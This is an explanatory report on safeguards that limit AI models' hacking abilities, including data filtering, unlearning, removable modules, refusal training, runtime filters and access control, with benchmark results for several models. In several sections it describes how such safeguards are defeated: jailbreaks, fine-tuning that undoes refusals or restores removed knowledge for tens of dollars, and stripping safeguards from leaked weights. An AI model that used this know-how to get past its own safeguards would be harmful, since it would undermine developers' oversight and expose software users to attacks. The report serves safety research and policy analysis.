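# Training-time and deployment-time safeguards for AI models with dangerous cyber capabilities

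## The points at which a safeguard can act

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, can find flaws in software and write exploits, which are working code that takes advantage of them. This ability helps defenders repair programs but also helps attackers break into them, so developers add two kinds of safeguards. A training-time safeguard changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, and so changes what the model learns or how it tends to respond. A deployment-time safeguard acts during use without changing the finished model, for instance by checking each request or limiting who may send one. Developers of advanced models usually combine several safeguards of both kinds. How well each one works depends a good deal on the stage of development or use at which it acts, and on who is trying to get past it.

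### From raw text to user

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes model development as starting with data. Developers collect text from across the internet, clean it and remove duplicates. During pretraining, which takes weeks or months, the model processes billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce its mistakes. The model gains broad knowledge of language, facts and programming, along with whatever the text contained about breaking into computers.

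Data filtering can act before training begins. The developer removes material such as detailed descriptions of attacks from the training data so that the model does not learn dangerous cyber skills from it. The usual tools are keyword filters and automatic classifiers that pick out high-risk documents, according to *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI.

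After pretraining, many developers add a stage called mid-training, a term with no standard definition. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) uses it for any phase between pretraining and final tuning that trains the model on more specialised data, often code and mathematics, mixed with general text. During this phase the learning rate, which sets how far each example moves the weights, falls almost to zero. *ReMiT* (2026) describes the phase as a natural window for adding skills.

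Mid-training offers a second chance to filter, perhaps an easier one, because there is less data and developers already sort it closely. *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (2025) describes models that score documents for quality, and similar scoring could mark attack material for removal. But selecting for quality can also favor dangerous material. *Data Strategies for Large Language Models* (2026) counts an example as high-quality when training on it improves the target objective. If the objective is coding skill, worked examples of bug-hunting may well score highly, and a developer who does not check for them could increase their share of the training data.

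Post-training comes next and turns the raw model into a usable assistant. Developers show it sample answers and then apply reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs and penalises others. Refusal training happens at this stage. According to *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026), developers typically start from a detailed written policy, derive examples from it, and train the model to refuse or flag malicious requests. Developers also use reinforcement learning to build skills, by rewarding correct answers to mathematics and programming problems. Developers who want a model to stay weak at exploitation presumably have to keep exploit-writing tasks out of this stage as well.

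At release, the developer decides who gets the model's weights. Anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model such as Kimi K3.1 Pro. Customers can use a closed model such as Claude Fable 5 only through the servers of its developer or a partner. A developer can also widen access in stages, or run a trusted access scheme that gives vetted users, such as security firms, a version with fewer restrictions.

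While a model is in use, a runtime filter can check its inputs and outputs. The filter is a classifier separate from the model's own refusals. Some filters are language models that read the text. Others, called probes, are small classifiers that need little compute and read the main model's internal activity as it runs. If a filter flags a request, it can block the answer or trigger a fallback, which sends the request to a less capable model. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) says such filters are standard for frontier models because training alone is not yet robust enough to prevent all misuse.

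### What a model can do and what it is willing to do

Data filtering targets a model's capability, and refusal training targets its willingness, which here means only a tendency in its responses. A runtime filter is a separate program that can block an exchange without changing either. Suppose someone asks for a working exploit and does not get one. If data filtering succeeded, the model tried but lacked the skill. If refusal training succeeded, the model had the skill but refused. If a runtime filter stopped the exchange, the model may have been both able and ready to answer.

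The three outcomes look alike to the person asking, but they leave different amounts of work for an attacker. To get around data filtering, an attacker has to supply the missing knowledge, either in the prompt or through further training, which the Frontier Model Forum acknowledges is possible. A model trained to refuse still has the knowledge, so a jailbreak (a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards) may be enough, as may adversarial fine-tuning (further training meant to undo refusals or restore a removed capability). The Frontier Model Forum says that safety training changes a model's surface behaviour but not its underlying capability, and that a few dozen harmful examples have sometimes reversed the training. A runtime filter no longer applies once someone runs the model's weights on another machine.

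In practice, capability and willingness are hard to separate. Models can piece together a skill from material that looks harmless in isolation, and Bengio and colleagues report that filtering seems to work better on broad domains of knowledge than on narrow behaviours. Offensive security is hard to filter out because much of it relies on ordinary programming, which no developer wants to remove. Unlearning, a family of methods that try to delete a capability after training, falls somewhere between limiting capability and limiting willingness. Modest retraining can often restore the capability, which suggests that unlearning had partly suppressed it rather than erased it.

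The industry has its own names for all this. Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) sorts safeguards by level (model, system and society) and by type:

| The Forum's type | What it covers | Nearest plain term |
|---|---|---|
| Capability limitation | Keeping knowledge or skills out of the weights, or removing them | Data filtering, unlearning |
| Behavioural alignment | Shaping how the model responds | Refusal training |
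| Detection and intervention | Spotting harmful use and acting on it | Runtime filters, account monitoring |
| Access control | Governing who can use which capabilities | Staged release, tiered access |
| Ecosystem | Helping others to defend themselves | Shared threat intelligence, support for defenders |

The categories do not fit perfectly. For example, trusted access is a form of access control, but the cyber report classes such programmes as ecosystem measures because they help defenders. The report described capability limitation for cyber as largely experimental and not widely used as of February 2026. The Forum represents companies that mostly sell access to closed models, so its account of normal practice leans towards safeguards that run on a company's own servers.

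### Dual use

Finding flaws in code is a dual-use capability, meaning that it serves both attackers and defenders. For example, a login page might have a mistake in its code that lets a visitor in without a password if they enter one odd input. The programmer who maintains the page could ask a model to point out any errors in the code, then patch the mistake it finds. An attacker who asks the same question about the same code gets the same answer and can use it to start developing an exploit. The request may not reveal whether the user plans to patch the flaw or exploit it.

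Claude Mythos Preview shows that the same cyber capabilities can serve both defense and attack. Mozilla said it had used the model to identify and patch 271 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser, according to *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos by reportedly guessing* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Anthropic restricted the model in April 2026 and declined to make it generally available because its skill at finding and exploiting unknown flaws could speed up attacks on major browsers and operating systems.

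Dual use complicates every kind of safeguard. Filtering training data to remove a model's ability to find software flaws also removes it for defenders such as Mozilla. Refusal training and runtime filters depend on inferring a user's purpose from text that often does not indicate it. Trusted access is based on the user's identity instead of the content of the request, but the Frontier Model Forum points out that people can fabricate credentials or change employers, and that manual vetting is hard to scale.

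### Four people who might misuse a model

Which safeguards still operate depends on where the misuser stands in relation to the weights.

| Misuser | Data filtering | Refusal training | Runtime filter | Access control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer of a closed model | Operates | Operates, unless a jailbreak succeeds | Operates | Operates |
| Downloader of open weights | Operates until retraining restores the skill | Removable | Absent, unless the user installs one | Absent |
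| Thief of closed weights | As for a downloader | Removable | Left behind | Already beaten |
| Insider | Operates if the internal version had it | Sometimes absent | Sometimes absent | Internal permissions and logs |

The customer faces the most obstacles because every request passes through the operator's servers. The operator can filter requests, monitor the customer's account over time and suspend it. However, some developers let customers fine-tune a closed model through its interface, which gives customers a little of the control they would have if they held the weights. The Frontier Model Forum suggests that developers screen the training data customers submit.

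Someone who downloads open weights faces almost no safeguards. Bengio and colleagues note that such a person can retrain the model, delete safety code and work out of the developer's sight, and that the developer cannot recall a copy once it is released. The only remaining barrier is what the model has not learned, so data filtering matters more for open-weight models than for closed ones. Bengio and colleagues call data filtering a promising defence against tampering, but they list the real-world effectiveness of such protections as a gap in the evidence.

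Someone who steals a model's weights is in the same position as someone who downloads an open-weight model, but usually has a better model. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that anyone who obtains the weights could strip the safeguards and redistribute the result at scale. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, though they doubted that AI data centres could withstand the best-resourced attackers. Theft may also do more damage when the developer has relied on runtime filters, because that developer had less reason to keep dangerous skills out of the weights.

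The insider is an employee or contractor with privileged access. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) explains why insiders may face weaker safeguards than paying customers do. Companies keep "helpful-only" versions of their models, without the usual safeguards, for testing. They also use new models internally before announcing them, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview for at least six weeks. That leaves ordinary corporate security, such as staff vetting, tiers of permission and logs of who ran what. An insider could also steal the model's weights or pass them to someone else.

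Contractors and partners increase the number of people who can get access to a restricted model. A handful of people in a private chat group reportedly gained access to Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it, in part because one of them worked for an Anthropic contractor. Quiroz-Gutierrez, relaying Bloomberg's reporting, writes that the group had not used the model for cyberattacks. Anthropic said it was investigating. A security executive quoted in the article estimated that thousands of people at the roughly 40 approved companies probably had access, which made a leak close to inevitable. That is one person's estimate, but any trusted access scheme carries a similar risk, because approving an organisation can give access to its whole staff.

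### Robustness, usefulness and verifiability

Three standards make such different safeguards comparable. One is robustness, the effort it takes to defeat a safeguard. For data filtering, this is measured by the amount of retraining needed to restore the skill, and for a runtime filter, by the hours skilled testers need to get past it. Refusal training needs tests with both prompts and fine-tuning. A robustness figure therefore means little unless readers know which of the four misusers the testers were imitating.

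Safeguards make a model less useful to legitimate users. Data filtering removes a skill for everyone who uses the model, including vetted defenders. Refusal training can cause over-refusal, where the model turns down reasonable requests. Runtime filters have to trade off catching harmful requests against allowing harmless ones. A developer may deliberately set a safety margin, a band of probably harmless requests that the filter blocks to miss fewer harmful ones. Filters can also add delay and computing cost. Strict vetting for trusted access is hardest on small organisations, which may lack the staff to meet its requirements.

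Safeguards also differ in how easily outsiders can verify them. Anyone can test an open-weight model directly to see whether it lacks a skill, but it is harder to confirm why, because developers seldom publish the training data. Runtime filters are harder to examine because they run on the provider's servers. *Beyond Training* (2026), which catalogues what vendors document about their controls, reports that Anthropic has not published a complete list of its refusal categories and that vendors keep details such as classifier weights and thresholds proprietary. A provider could also change a threshold overnight, which would make earlier outside tests out of date.

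### What exploit benchmarks and cyber ranges measure

An exploit benchmark gives a model programs with known flaws and counts how often it produces code that takes advantage of them. A cyber range is a simulated computer network where evaluators can safely test whether a model can link the many steps of an attack, from a first foothold to control of the network. The Frontier Model Forum lists several reasons for caution with both. The answers may have been in the model's training data. Results depend heavily on the tools and instructions that testers supply, which differ between developers. Ranges may also lack active defenders, so success there can overstate what a model could do on a defended network.

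A low benchmark score alone does not show whether a model is unable or unwilling to do a task, which makes safeguards harder to compare. Developers often deal with this by testing a model before and after applying safeguards. The difference between the two scores shows how much the refusals and filters contribute. Data filtering can't be tested this way, because there is no earlier, unfiltered version of the model. To measure its effect properly, a developer has to train an otherwise identical model on the unfiltered data, which at full scale means paying for a second training run.

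## Controlled experiments on filtering training data

Measuring the effect of data filtering takes a second training run, so the published experiments use models much smaller than those that leading companies sell. Nearly all of these experiments removed data on biology or medicine rather than hacking. The results for those subjects are encouraging, but it is unclear how far they apply to hacking.

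### Removing dangerous biology

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights). Each model was trained on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). One was trained on unfiltered data, and the others on a similar mixture without documents on topics that could help someone make a biological weapon.

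The filter had two stages. First, a program searched every document for specialist terms, which a language model had picked out of about 24,000 papers on dual-use biology. More than 90% of documents passed this search and went straight into the training set. A small classifier then sorted the rest by meaning, so that harmless pages about pathogens could be kept. Filtering used less than 1% as much compute as training. For the main pretraining text, though, the team skipped the classifier and removed every document the search flagged, about 8.4% of the total. They used the classifier in one version of the mid-training data, where it reduced the share of documents removed from 9.4% to 5%.

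The team tested the models with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice quiz on knowledge that is close to bioweapons work but fairly harmless in itself. Always picking the longest answer scored 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing, so the team removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone and built a second version that never shows the model the options side by side. On that version, the filtered models scored at about chance level. On the multiple-choice version, they still scored clearly lower than the unfiltered model, but circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a finished model's internal processing of harmful text, lowered scores slightly more. Filtering caused no apparent drop in general knowledge, common sense or reading.

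The team then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the models on the same collection of papers that had supplied the filter's word list, for up to 10,000 steps (a step is one update of the weights) and 305 million tokens. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this fine-tuning as models with the best safeguards added after training. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles unrelated to bioweapons quickly weakened the protection from circuit breaking but had no such effect on the filtered models.

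O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone able to run a hundred training steps could run thousands more at little extra cost. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that ten thousand steps take about ten hours on a single high-end Nvidia chip and cost roughly $50, and they treat that as enough to reverse the filtering. Their estimate assumes that the attacker already has suitable text. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that getting this text is the main obstacle, because the WMDP datasets and quizzes cost over $200,000 to make.

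Even careful filtering also can't stop a model from using information supplied in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers and let the models read the relevant summary before answering. The filtered models did well, even though they hadn't learned the facts in training. Circuit breaking did block these answers, so the two methods complement each other, but no combination withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text. O'Brien and colleagues add that a person who can find the right document could read it themselves, in which case the model may not be adding much.

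### Filtering tokens instead of documents

Filtering out whole documents can discard useful text along with the unwanted text. GPT-2, an early language model, learned some basic French from stray phrases in otherwise English pages. Deleting every page that contained French would also have removed a lot of good English. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tried removing only the unwanted words.

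The researchers lacked the resources to train models large enough to show dangerous skills, so they used medicine as a stand-in for the knowledge to remove and biology as the neighbouring subject to keep. A classifier marked each token in the training text as medical or not. In one version of the method, the model could read the marked tokens but was not trained to predict them. In another, a blank placeholder replaced them, which removed the medical content completely but left gaps in the surrounding sentences.

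Rathi and Radford then varied the filter's strictness, from dropping 3% of all tokens to dropping half. For the same loss of medical knowledge, token filtering caused a smaller loss of biology knowledge than document filtering. Models of 1.8 billion parameters trained this way scored around chance on two medical licensing and entrance exams. They lost a little knowledge of biology and no measurable knowledge of other sciences.

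The headline result is a 7,000-fold "compute slowdown". The measure depends on loss, a number for how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. More training lowers the loss. The slowdown is a ratio:

compute slowdown = compute spent on the filtered model ÷ compute an unfiltered model needs to reach the same loss on medical text

Suppose training the filtered model takes 7,000 hours on some cluster of chips. Token filtering caused a slowdown of 7,000, so an unfiltered model could predict medical text equally well after one hour on the same cluster. Document filtering caused a slowdown of around 30, so the unfiltered model would need about 233 hours. Token filtering therefore made almost all of the training compute useless for predicting medical text, as intended.

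The 7,000-fold figure seems to come from extending Rathi and Radford's curve beyond the models they measured, so "thousands" may be a safer reading. They gave larger models proportionally more text, so compute grows roughly with the square of model size. A model that needs 7,000 times less compute than one with 1.8 billion parameters would therefore be about 84 times smaller (the square root of 7,000), with about 21 million parameters. The smallest model they trained had 61 million. The evidence is stronger that the slowdown grew with model size, for both document filtering and token filtering.

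The ratio of 7,000 describes a model that never gets the text the filter removed. It doesn't measure the compute needed to undo the filter, because an attacker who has that text can fine-tune on it, which takes far less compute than training from scratch.

Small labelling errors weakened the filter a lot, although a stricter threshold could make up for a poor classifier if the model was large enough. The model trained on text with blanked-out tokens could still learn to refuse. After refusal training, it refused medical questions twice as often as an unfiltered model did, while still answering ordinary ones. The model trained on filtered documents refused medical and ordinary questions at nearly the same rate.

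### Unlearning, and how long removal lasts

Unlearning is much easier to try than filtering because developers can apply it to a finished model, while they must decide to filter before training starts. A widely used unlearning method called RMU continues training the model so that dangerous text produces scrambled internal activity and other text produces the usual activity. RMU can lower quiz scores as much as filtering does, but the knowledge comes back.

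In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared nine unlearning methods on recent open-weight models. RMU cut Qwen3.5's score on the WMDP-Bio benchmark from 83% to 44%. When they then fine-tuned the model on 250 million tokens of general instructions, with the life-science material removed, the score rose back to 78%. This fine-tuning was not an attack, so a business that adapted the model for customer service could restore the knowledge by accident.

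Filtered models consistently hold out longer against deliberate retraining than unlearned ones, but the size of the advantage varies:

- Rathi and Radford found that their largest models needed 1.5 times as many tokens to recover from document filtering as from RMU, and 13 times as many to recover from blanked-out tokens.
- Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, removed biology from a small model trained on Wikipedia. Recovery took 13 million tokens after RMU and 85 to 92 million after filtering, about seven times as many.
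- O'Brien and colleagues put the gap at more than ten times, with circuit breaking as the main rival.

These teams used different models, different attacks and different definitions of recovery, so the ratios are not estimates of one quantity.

The protection from filtering can still be cheap to break in absolute terms. Maiwald and colleagues, several of them at the UK AI Security Institute, removed viral proteins from the training data of protein language models, which learn from sequences of amino acids instead of sentences. Filtering hurt the models' predictions about viral proteins and left other predictions almost unchanged. When the team fine-tuned the models on the missing sequences, even the largest, with 3 billion parameters, recovered fully after 12 to 20 hours on one chip, at a cost of $47 to $79.

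Recovery took almost no compute for the smallest models and more for larger ones. It is less clear whether the compute needed for recovery grows as fast as the compute needed for training. In Maiwald and colleagues' experiment, larger models needed a larger share of their original training tokens to recover. Rathi and Radford found that larger language models needed a smaller share. If their result holds for much larger models, the compute an attacker needs would grow more slowly than the compute the developer needs.

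So filtering is a real obstacle for someone who lacks either a good collection of the missing text or the skill to fine-tune a model, but it does little against someone who has both.

### Confining knowledge to removable parts

Filtering produces only one model, so a developer who also wants a full version for vetted users has to pay for more training. Several teams have tried to get both versions from one training run by steering dangerous knowledge into a part of the network that the developer can later delete.

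The idea comes from *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024). Each training example normally produces a gradient, a set of small corrections to every weight in the model. Gradient routing blocks some of those corrections, so examples on a chosen subject change only the weights in a chosen region of the model. Deleting that region after training should remove what the model learned there.

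Shilov and colleagues refined this into selective gradient masking. Biology articles could update only a small reserved set of weights. Those weights were switched off during training on general articles, so the model did not learn to depend on them. After the weights were deleted, the model had less knowledge of biology than a model trained on filtered data with the same general ability. Reaching a given level of general knowledge took about 6% more compute.

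Gradient masking's main advantage is that it tolerates labelling mistakes. If a filter misses a dangerous document, the whole model learns from it. With gradient masking, unlabelled dangerous documents mostly change the reserved region, because that region has already specialised in the subject. Leakage into the rest of the network shrank as models grew, although the largest model in that test had only 64 million parameters.

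In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) used several removable modules at once. Their method, GRAM, adds a small group of neurons to every layer for each restricted subject. They trained an 800-million-parameter model on web text, code and scientific papers, with separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialised code. Each module can be on or off, which gives 16 possible models.

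The researchers compared GRAM with five models trained separately on filtered data. GRAM closely matched them using a fifth of the total training compute, and it resisted a small fine-tuning attack about as well. When the researchers hid half of the subject labels, GRAM did better than filtering, though it still retained substantial knowledge of the restricted subjects. With its modules deleted, it predicted those subjects as well as an ordinary model does 60% of the way through training, compared with 85% for filtering.

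In runs from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, both methods removed more as models grew. Roland and colleagues suggest this is because small models improve on any subject mostly by learning general features of language, which they can learn from any text. Large models have already learned those features, so their further progress depends on text about the subject itself.

Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* says that GRAM is not in any Claude model and that the company is unsure whether it ever will be. Roland and colleagues also do not know how refusal training and other post-training would affect the separation.

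All of these methods must be used from the start of training. Jin and colleagues' method, REX, can be applied to a finished model if it is a mixture of experts. Such a model is divided into many small sub-networks, called experts, and only a few of them process each token. REX adds eight new experts to each layer and trains them on the hazardous text, while general text trains only the original experts. The developer then deletes the new experts and applies a light round of RMU to remove any remaining hazardous knowledge.

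Jin and colleagues tested REX on cybersecurity as well as biology, using the WMDP-Cyber quiz. The scores below are percentages, measured after the same 250 million tokens of general fine-tuning. Random guessing would score 25%.

| Version | Qwen3.5 | Intern-S2 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 55.3 | 59.1 | 51.1 |
| REX, with the added experts | 50.3 | 55.8 | 45.1 |
| REX, added experts deleted | 27.3 | 29.8 | 34.0 |
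| RMU alone | 40.6 | 51.2 | 35.7 |

On two of the three models, the restricted version stayed close to chance and the full version kept most of its knowledge. On Gemma 4, REX was barely ahead of RMU. The comparison also favors REX more than it appears to, because Jin and colleagues fine-tuned the full REX model and deleted the experts afterwards, so anything the model relearned about hacking tended to go into the experts and be deleted with them. A developer can do this before release, but someone who downloads the restricted version would be fine-tuning a model whose experts are already gone, so these scores do not predict how well it would resist an attack.

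### From biology to hacking

Two of these experiments involved cyber material directly. Roland and colleagues trained several of their filtered models without the cybersecurity papers, and Jin and colleagues removed cyber knowledge from models that already had it. But Roland and colleagues measured how well their models predict the next token in research papers, and Jin and colleagues used a multiple-choice quiz. Neither test measured whether a model could find a flaw in a program or write an exploit. There appears to be no published controlled experiment in which researchers filtered attack material out of the training text and then measured hacking skill. The makers of Kimi K3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5 held back cyber training from models they released, but these releases were not controlled experiments.

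The argument that biology's results will carry over to hacking starts with why filtering sometimes fails. Earlier researchers filtered toxic text out of training data and found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to talk into bad behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works on knowledge but not on tendencies. A model can pick up rudeness from almost any text because it requires no special information. Precise technical facts come from a small number of documents, so removing those documents removes the facts. Much of hacking consists of such facts, for example the details of a known flaw in a particular version of a program.

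Cyber text also seems possible to find at scale. *RedSage* (2026) describes a small classifier that searched a web collection of about 15 trillion tokens for cybersecurity material to train a specialist model. A developer could use the same kind of classifier to remove such text from training data. However, O'Brien and colleagues hoped that a shortage of good text would slow down anyone trying to restore dangerous biology knowledge, and that hope is weaker for cyber because security writing is easy to find on the open web.

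The main reason for doubt is that hacking is also a skill, which overlaps heavily with programming. Finding an unknown flaw means reading code closely and working out what it does in cases its author didn't consider, as good programmers do every day. As Bengio and colleagues noted, filtering seems to suit broad domains of knowledge better than narrow behaviours. Exploit-writing may be a narrow use of a broad ability. Roland and colleagues acknowledge that clean separation may be impossible by any method when a restricted capability overlaps enough with a wanted one. Rathi and Radford point out that their classifier finds tokens that are *about* a subject, which may not be the tokens that make a model good at it. For example, an ordinary bug report might teach a model more about exploitable mistakes than an article on hacking does.

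A little evidence suggests that hacking skill does not simply follow from coding skill. *Feyospace-v1* (2026) compares related models on capture-the-flag contests, in which players break into deliberately vulnerable programs. Extra training aimed at coding sometimes improved the results and sometimes made them much worse, depending on whether the examples also taught reasoning about security. This suggests that security reasoning is partly a separate skill, which a developer could in principle leave out of training. The support for filtering is weak, though, because the extra training came late, presumably after the models had already been trained on plenty of text about security.

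Deleting the experts in REX's cyber removal reduced general exam scores by less than one point, but this adds little support because Jin and colleagues' general tests did not measure programming, where any damage would be most likely to appear. The tests covered exam knowledge, common sense, school mathematics and following instructions.

The open-book problem is probably worse for cyber as well. O'Brien and colleagues could reasonably say that a person who finds a biology paper can read it without a model's help. But a hacking agent that looks up a description of a flaw can then write code, run it and correct its mistakes, which is most of the labour. On the present evidence, filtering should make a model worse at recalling known attacks, but it is much less certain that filtering would stop a strong programming model from finding new ones.

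### The early case for leaving security material out

People argued for filtering cyber material before anyone had run these experiments. *On excluding dangerous information from training*, an online essay by a writer with a background in cybersecurity, proposed leaving out records of specific vulnerabilities, exploitation techniques and hacking tools. The author expected that a classifier could easily find such text, that most users would not miss it, and that professionals who needed it could train their own narrow models. An attacker would have to supply the missing knowledge, which takes money and expertise.

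A commenter objected that a model ignorant of security would write insecure code. People in a hurry would ignore any warning and put the code online, and criminals would take over their servers. The author persuaded the commenter that writing safe code and attacking it call for different knowledge. A programmer needs to know the common mistakes and how to avoid them, and that material could stay in the training data. Programmers rarely need to know how attackers get around an operating system's built-in defences, because the system and the compiler handle those defences for them.

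The distinction is useful, but it covers only people who write new code. People who look for flaws in existing software, as Mozilla did with Firefox, need much of the material the essay would remove. The essay also assumes that a filter can safely miss some documents because models need many examples to learn anything. That assumption has become doubtful. Rathi and Radford, and Shilov and colleagues, worry that larger models learn from fewer examples, so a handful of missed documents could matter.

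### Whether to filter closed models

The case for filtering training data is strongest for open-weight models. It is disputed for models with private weights, whose developers have other options.

Opponents say that filtering training data is a poor choice for such a company. Removing only the most dangerous documents may have little effect, and removing enough to reduce the danger could make the model less useful for legitimate work. A runtime filter lets legitimate users keep access to the knowledge, and the company can update the filter when a new jailbreak appears. Restoring knowledge removed by data filtering takes more training. Anthropic calls data filtering "a blunt instrument" for this reason, and says that training separate frontier models for the public and for vetted users would be prohibitively expensive.

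Supporters of data filtering reply that runtime filters sometimes fail, and that a model can't provide what it never learned. O'Brien and colleagues add that if a model resists determined attempts to retrain it, the developer has strong evidence that the ability is missing, not just hidden. Outsiders would still find it hard to prove what the model was trained on.

Developers can also serve trusted users and everyone else more cheaply than by training two models from the start. Rathi and Radford suggest training a model on filtered text first, then teaching the missing subject to a second copy for trusted users. They found that most of filtering's effect comes early in training, so this should be reasonably efficient for the developer but still quite expensive for an attacker. O'Brien and colleagues propose a simpler approach, which relies on a filtered model's ability to use information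 it is given. Everyone uses the filtered model, but it can consult a restricted library only when a trusted user is asking.

The harder objection is that capable models may not need the missing text, because they can search for it or work it out from what they already know. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues replied to this objection in an online discussion of GRAM, saying that rebuilding knowledge inside a conversation takes extra computing and happens where the developer can see it. If a model must read thousands of pages on a forbidden subject before it can help, a monitor has many chances to detect this. Rathi and Radford make a similar point about models that have to reason at length. This answer applies only while the developer can watch the model, which rules out open models. It also assumes that the monitor can recognise the dangerous subject, which is harder in cyber because the pages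 a model reads while developing an exploit may be ordinary documentation and source code.

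## Released models whose makers held back cyber training

The experiments on data filtering used small models and mostly removed biology text. Two companies have tried a milder form of filtering on full-size models and then released them. Anthropic left cybersecurity tasks out of the training of some Claude Opus models, and the Chinese company Moonshot AI removed security material from the later stages of training for Kimi K3.1 Pro. Neither company is publicly known to have removed security text from pretraining, so the models were probably trained on a great deal of it. Their releases give some idea of how much hacking skill a strong programming model picks up when nobody sets out to teach it, but they can't show whether thorough filtering would prevent this.

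### Claude Opus without cyber tasks

Anthropic first tried to limit a model's cyber skills with Claude Opus 4.7, released in April 2026. During training, it experimented with ways to "differentially reduce" those skills, meaning to lower them more than the model's other skills. According to *Introducing Claude Opus 5*, Anthropic's July 2026 announcement of that model, the company intentionally avoided training its next two models, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, on cyber tasks.

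A cyber task in this sense would be a reinforcement learning exercise, such as a flawed program that the model is rewarded for breaking into. Without such exercises, the model loses that practice but keeps whatever it learned from the text it was trained on. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5, a report on the model's tests and safeguards, describes how the company cleaned its training data by removing duplicates and classifying documents. That description doesn't mention removing security text. Anthropic says only that it did not "deliberately" train the model on cybersecurity, and ordinary programming exercises can contain security problems that nobody chose to include, as Moonshot found in its data.

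To measure how much skill Opus 5 had anyway, Anthropic tested it with the safeguards off and compared it with other models. Opus 4.8 had also gone without cyber training. Claude Mythos 5, from June 2026, has stronger hacking skills, and Anthropic restricts access to it. The tests differ in how much help they give the model:

- OSS-Fuzz, Anthropic's own test, covers about 830 starting points in 228 open-source projects. The model gets no hint about where a flaw might be. It has to find one and take the exploit as far as it can.
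- Firefox 147 supplies crashes that an earlier Claude model found in that version of the browser. The model has to pick a promising crash and build an exploit from it. The test leaves out the browser's sandbox and other outer defences, so a success here would not be enough to take over a real user's computer.
- ExploitBench covers 41 recent flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The model gets the flawed version along with the patch that fixes it. Full success means arbitrary code execution, the ability to run any code on the target.
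- CyScenarioBench, from the security company Irregular, asks for a multi-stage attack on a simulated network that has monitoring and simulated employees. Anthropic used nine of its challenges.

| Test and measure | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz, targets with any success | 38.5% | 79.4% | about 80% |
| OSS-Fuzz, full exploits | 0 | 4 | 13 |
| Firefox 147, attempts with at least partial success | 68.8% | 87.2% | 90.0% |
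| Firefox 147, attempts with a full exploit | 8.8% | 52.4% | 88.4% |
| ExploitBench, full exploits | 2 | 99 | 132 |
| CyScenarioBench, challenges solved | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% |

The jump in exploit skill from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 casts doubt on how well holding back cyber training works. Neither model had cyber training, yet full exploits on ExploitBench rose from two to 99, and the success rate on Firefox rose from about one attempt in eleven to more than half. Anthropic thinks these skills probably came from general improvements in the model. If so, a developer can leave out cyber tasks and still end up with most of the skill one generation later, as a by-product of better programming and reasoning.

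Opus 5 is still less capable than Mythos 5, mainly at exploiting flaws. On OSS-Fuzz, the two models made some progress on almost the same share of targets, but Mythos 5 completed 13 exploits and Opus 5 completed four. Luck could explain part of a gap between such small numbers, but not the gap on Firefox, where Mythos 5 produced 221 full exploits in 250 attempts and Opus 5 produced 131. Opus 5 got at least partway almost as often, but it turned only 60% of its partial successes into full exploits, compared with 98% for Mythos 5. Anthropic also takes the Firefox scores as a sign that Opus 5 nearly matches Mythos 5 at finding flaws, but the test gives the model the crashes at the start, so the scores are weak evidence for that claim.

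Holding back cyber training would plausibly weaken a model's ability to exploit flaws more than its ability to find them. Finding a flaw is close to ordinary code review, which a programming model does constantly. Getting past a modern browser's defences is a more specialised skill, and a model that never practised it should be worse at it. This would be a fairly good outcome for defenders, who mostly need to find and fix flaws.

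But the missing cyber tasks may be only one of many differences between Opus 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic didn't say in its announcement how much cyber training Mythos 5 had. Exploiting a flaw is also harder than finding one. Opus 4.8 had some success on more than a third of the OSS-Fuzz targets without completing a single exploit, so the gap in exploits may reflect general ability, with Opus 5 more capable than Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 more capable than both. However, Opus 5 beat every other model on Frontier-Bench, a test of software engineering, so a general weakness at programming can't easily explain why it fell behind on exploits. To find out how much the missing tasks mattered, Anthropic would have to train a second Opus 5 with cyber tasks included.

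The gap between Opus 5 and Mythos 5 seems to narrow when a test gives the model more information. Opus 5 completed 31% as many exploits as Mythos 5 on OSS-Fuzz, where the model gets no hint, 59% as many on Firefox, where it starts from crashes, and 75% as many on ExploitBench, where it has the patch. Anthropic also ran ExploitGym, which supplies a triggering input for each of 869 real flaws, and says Opus 5 approached Mythos 5 when attempts were limited to two hours. These tests use different software and scoring, so the trend is only suggestive. If it holds, restrained training protects less against attackers who exploit published flaws in unpatched systems than against those who look for new ones.

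Anthropic gave Opus 5 runtime filters as well as holding back cyber training, because the model approached Mythos 5 on some tests. The filters are much like those on Claude Fable 5, but loose enough to let users look for flaws in source code.

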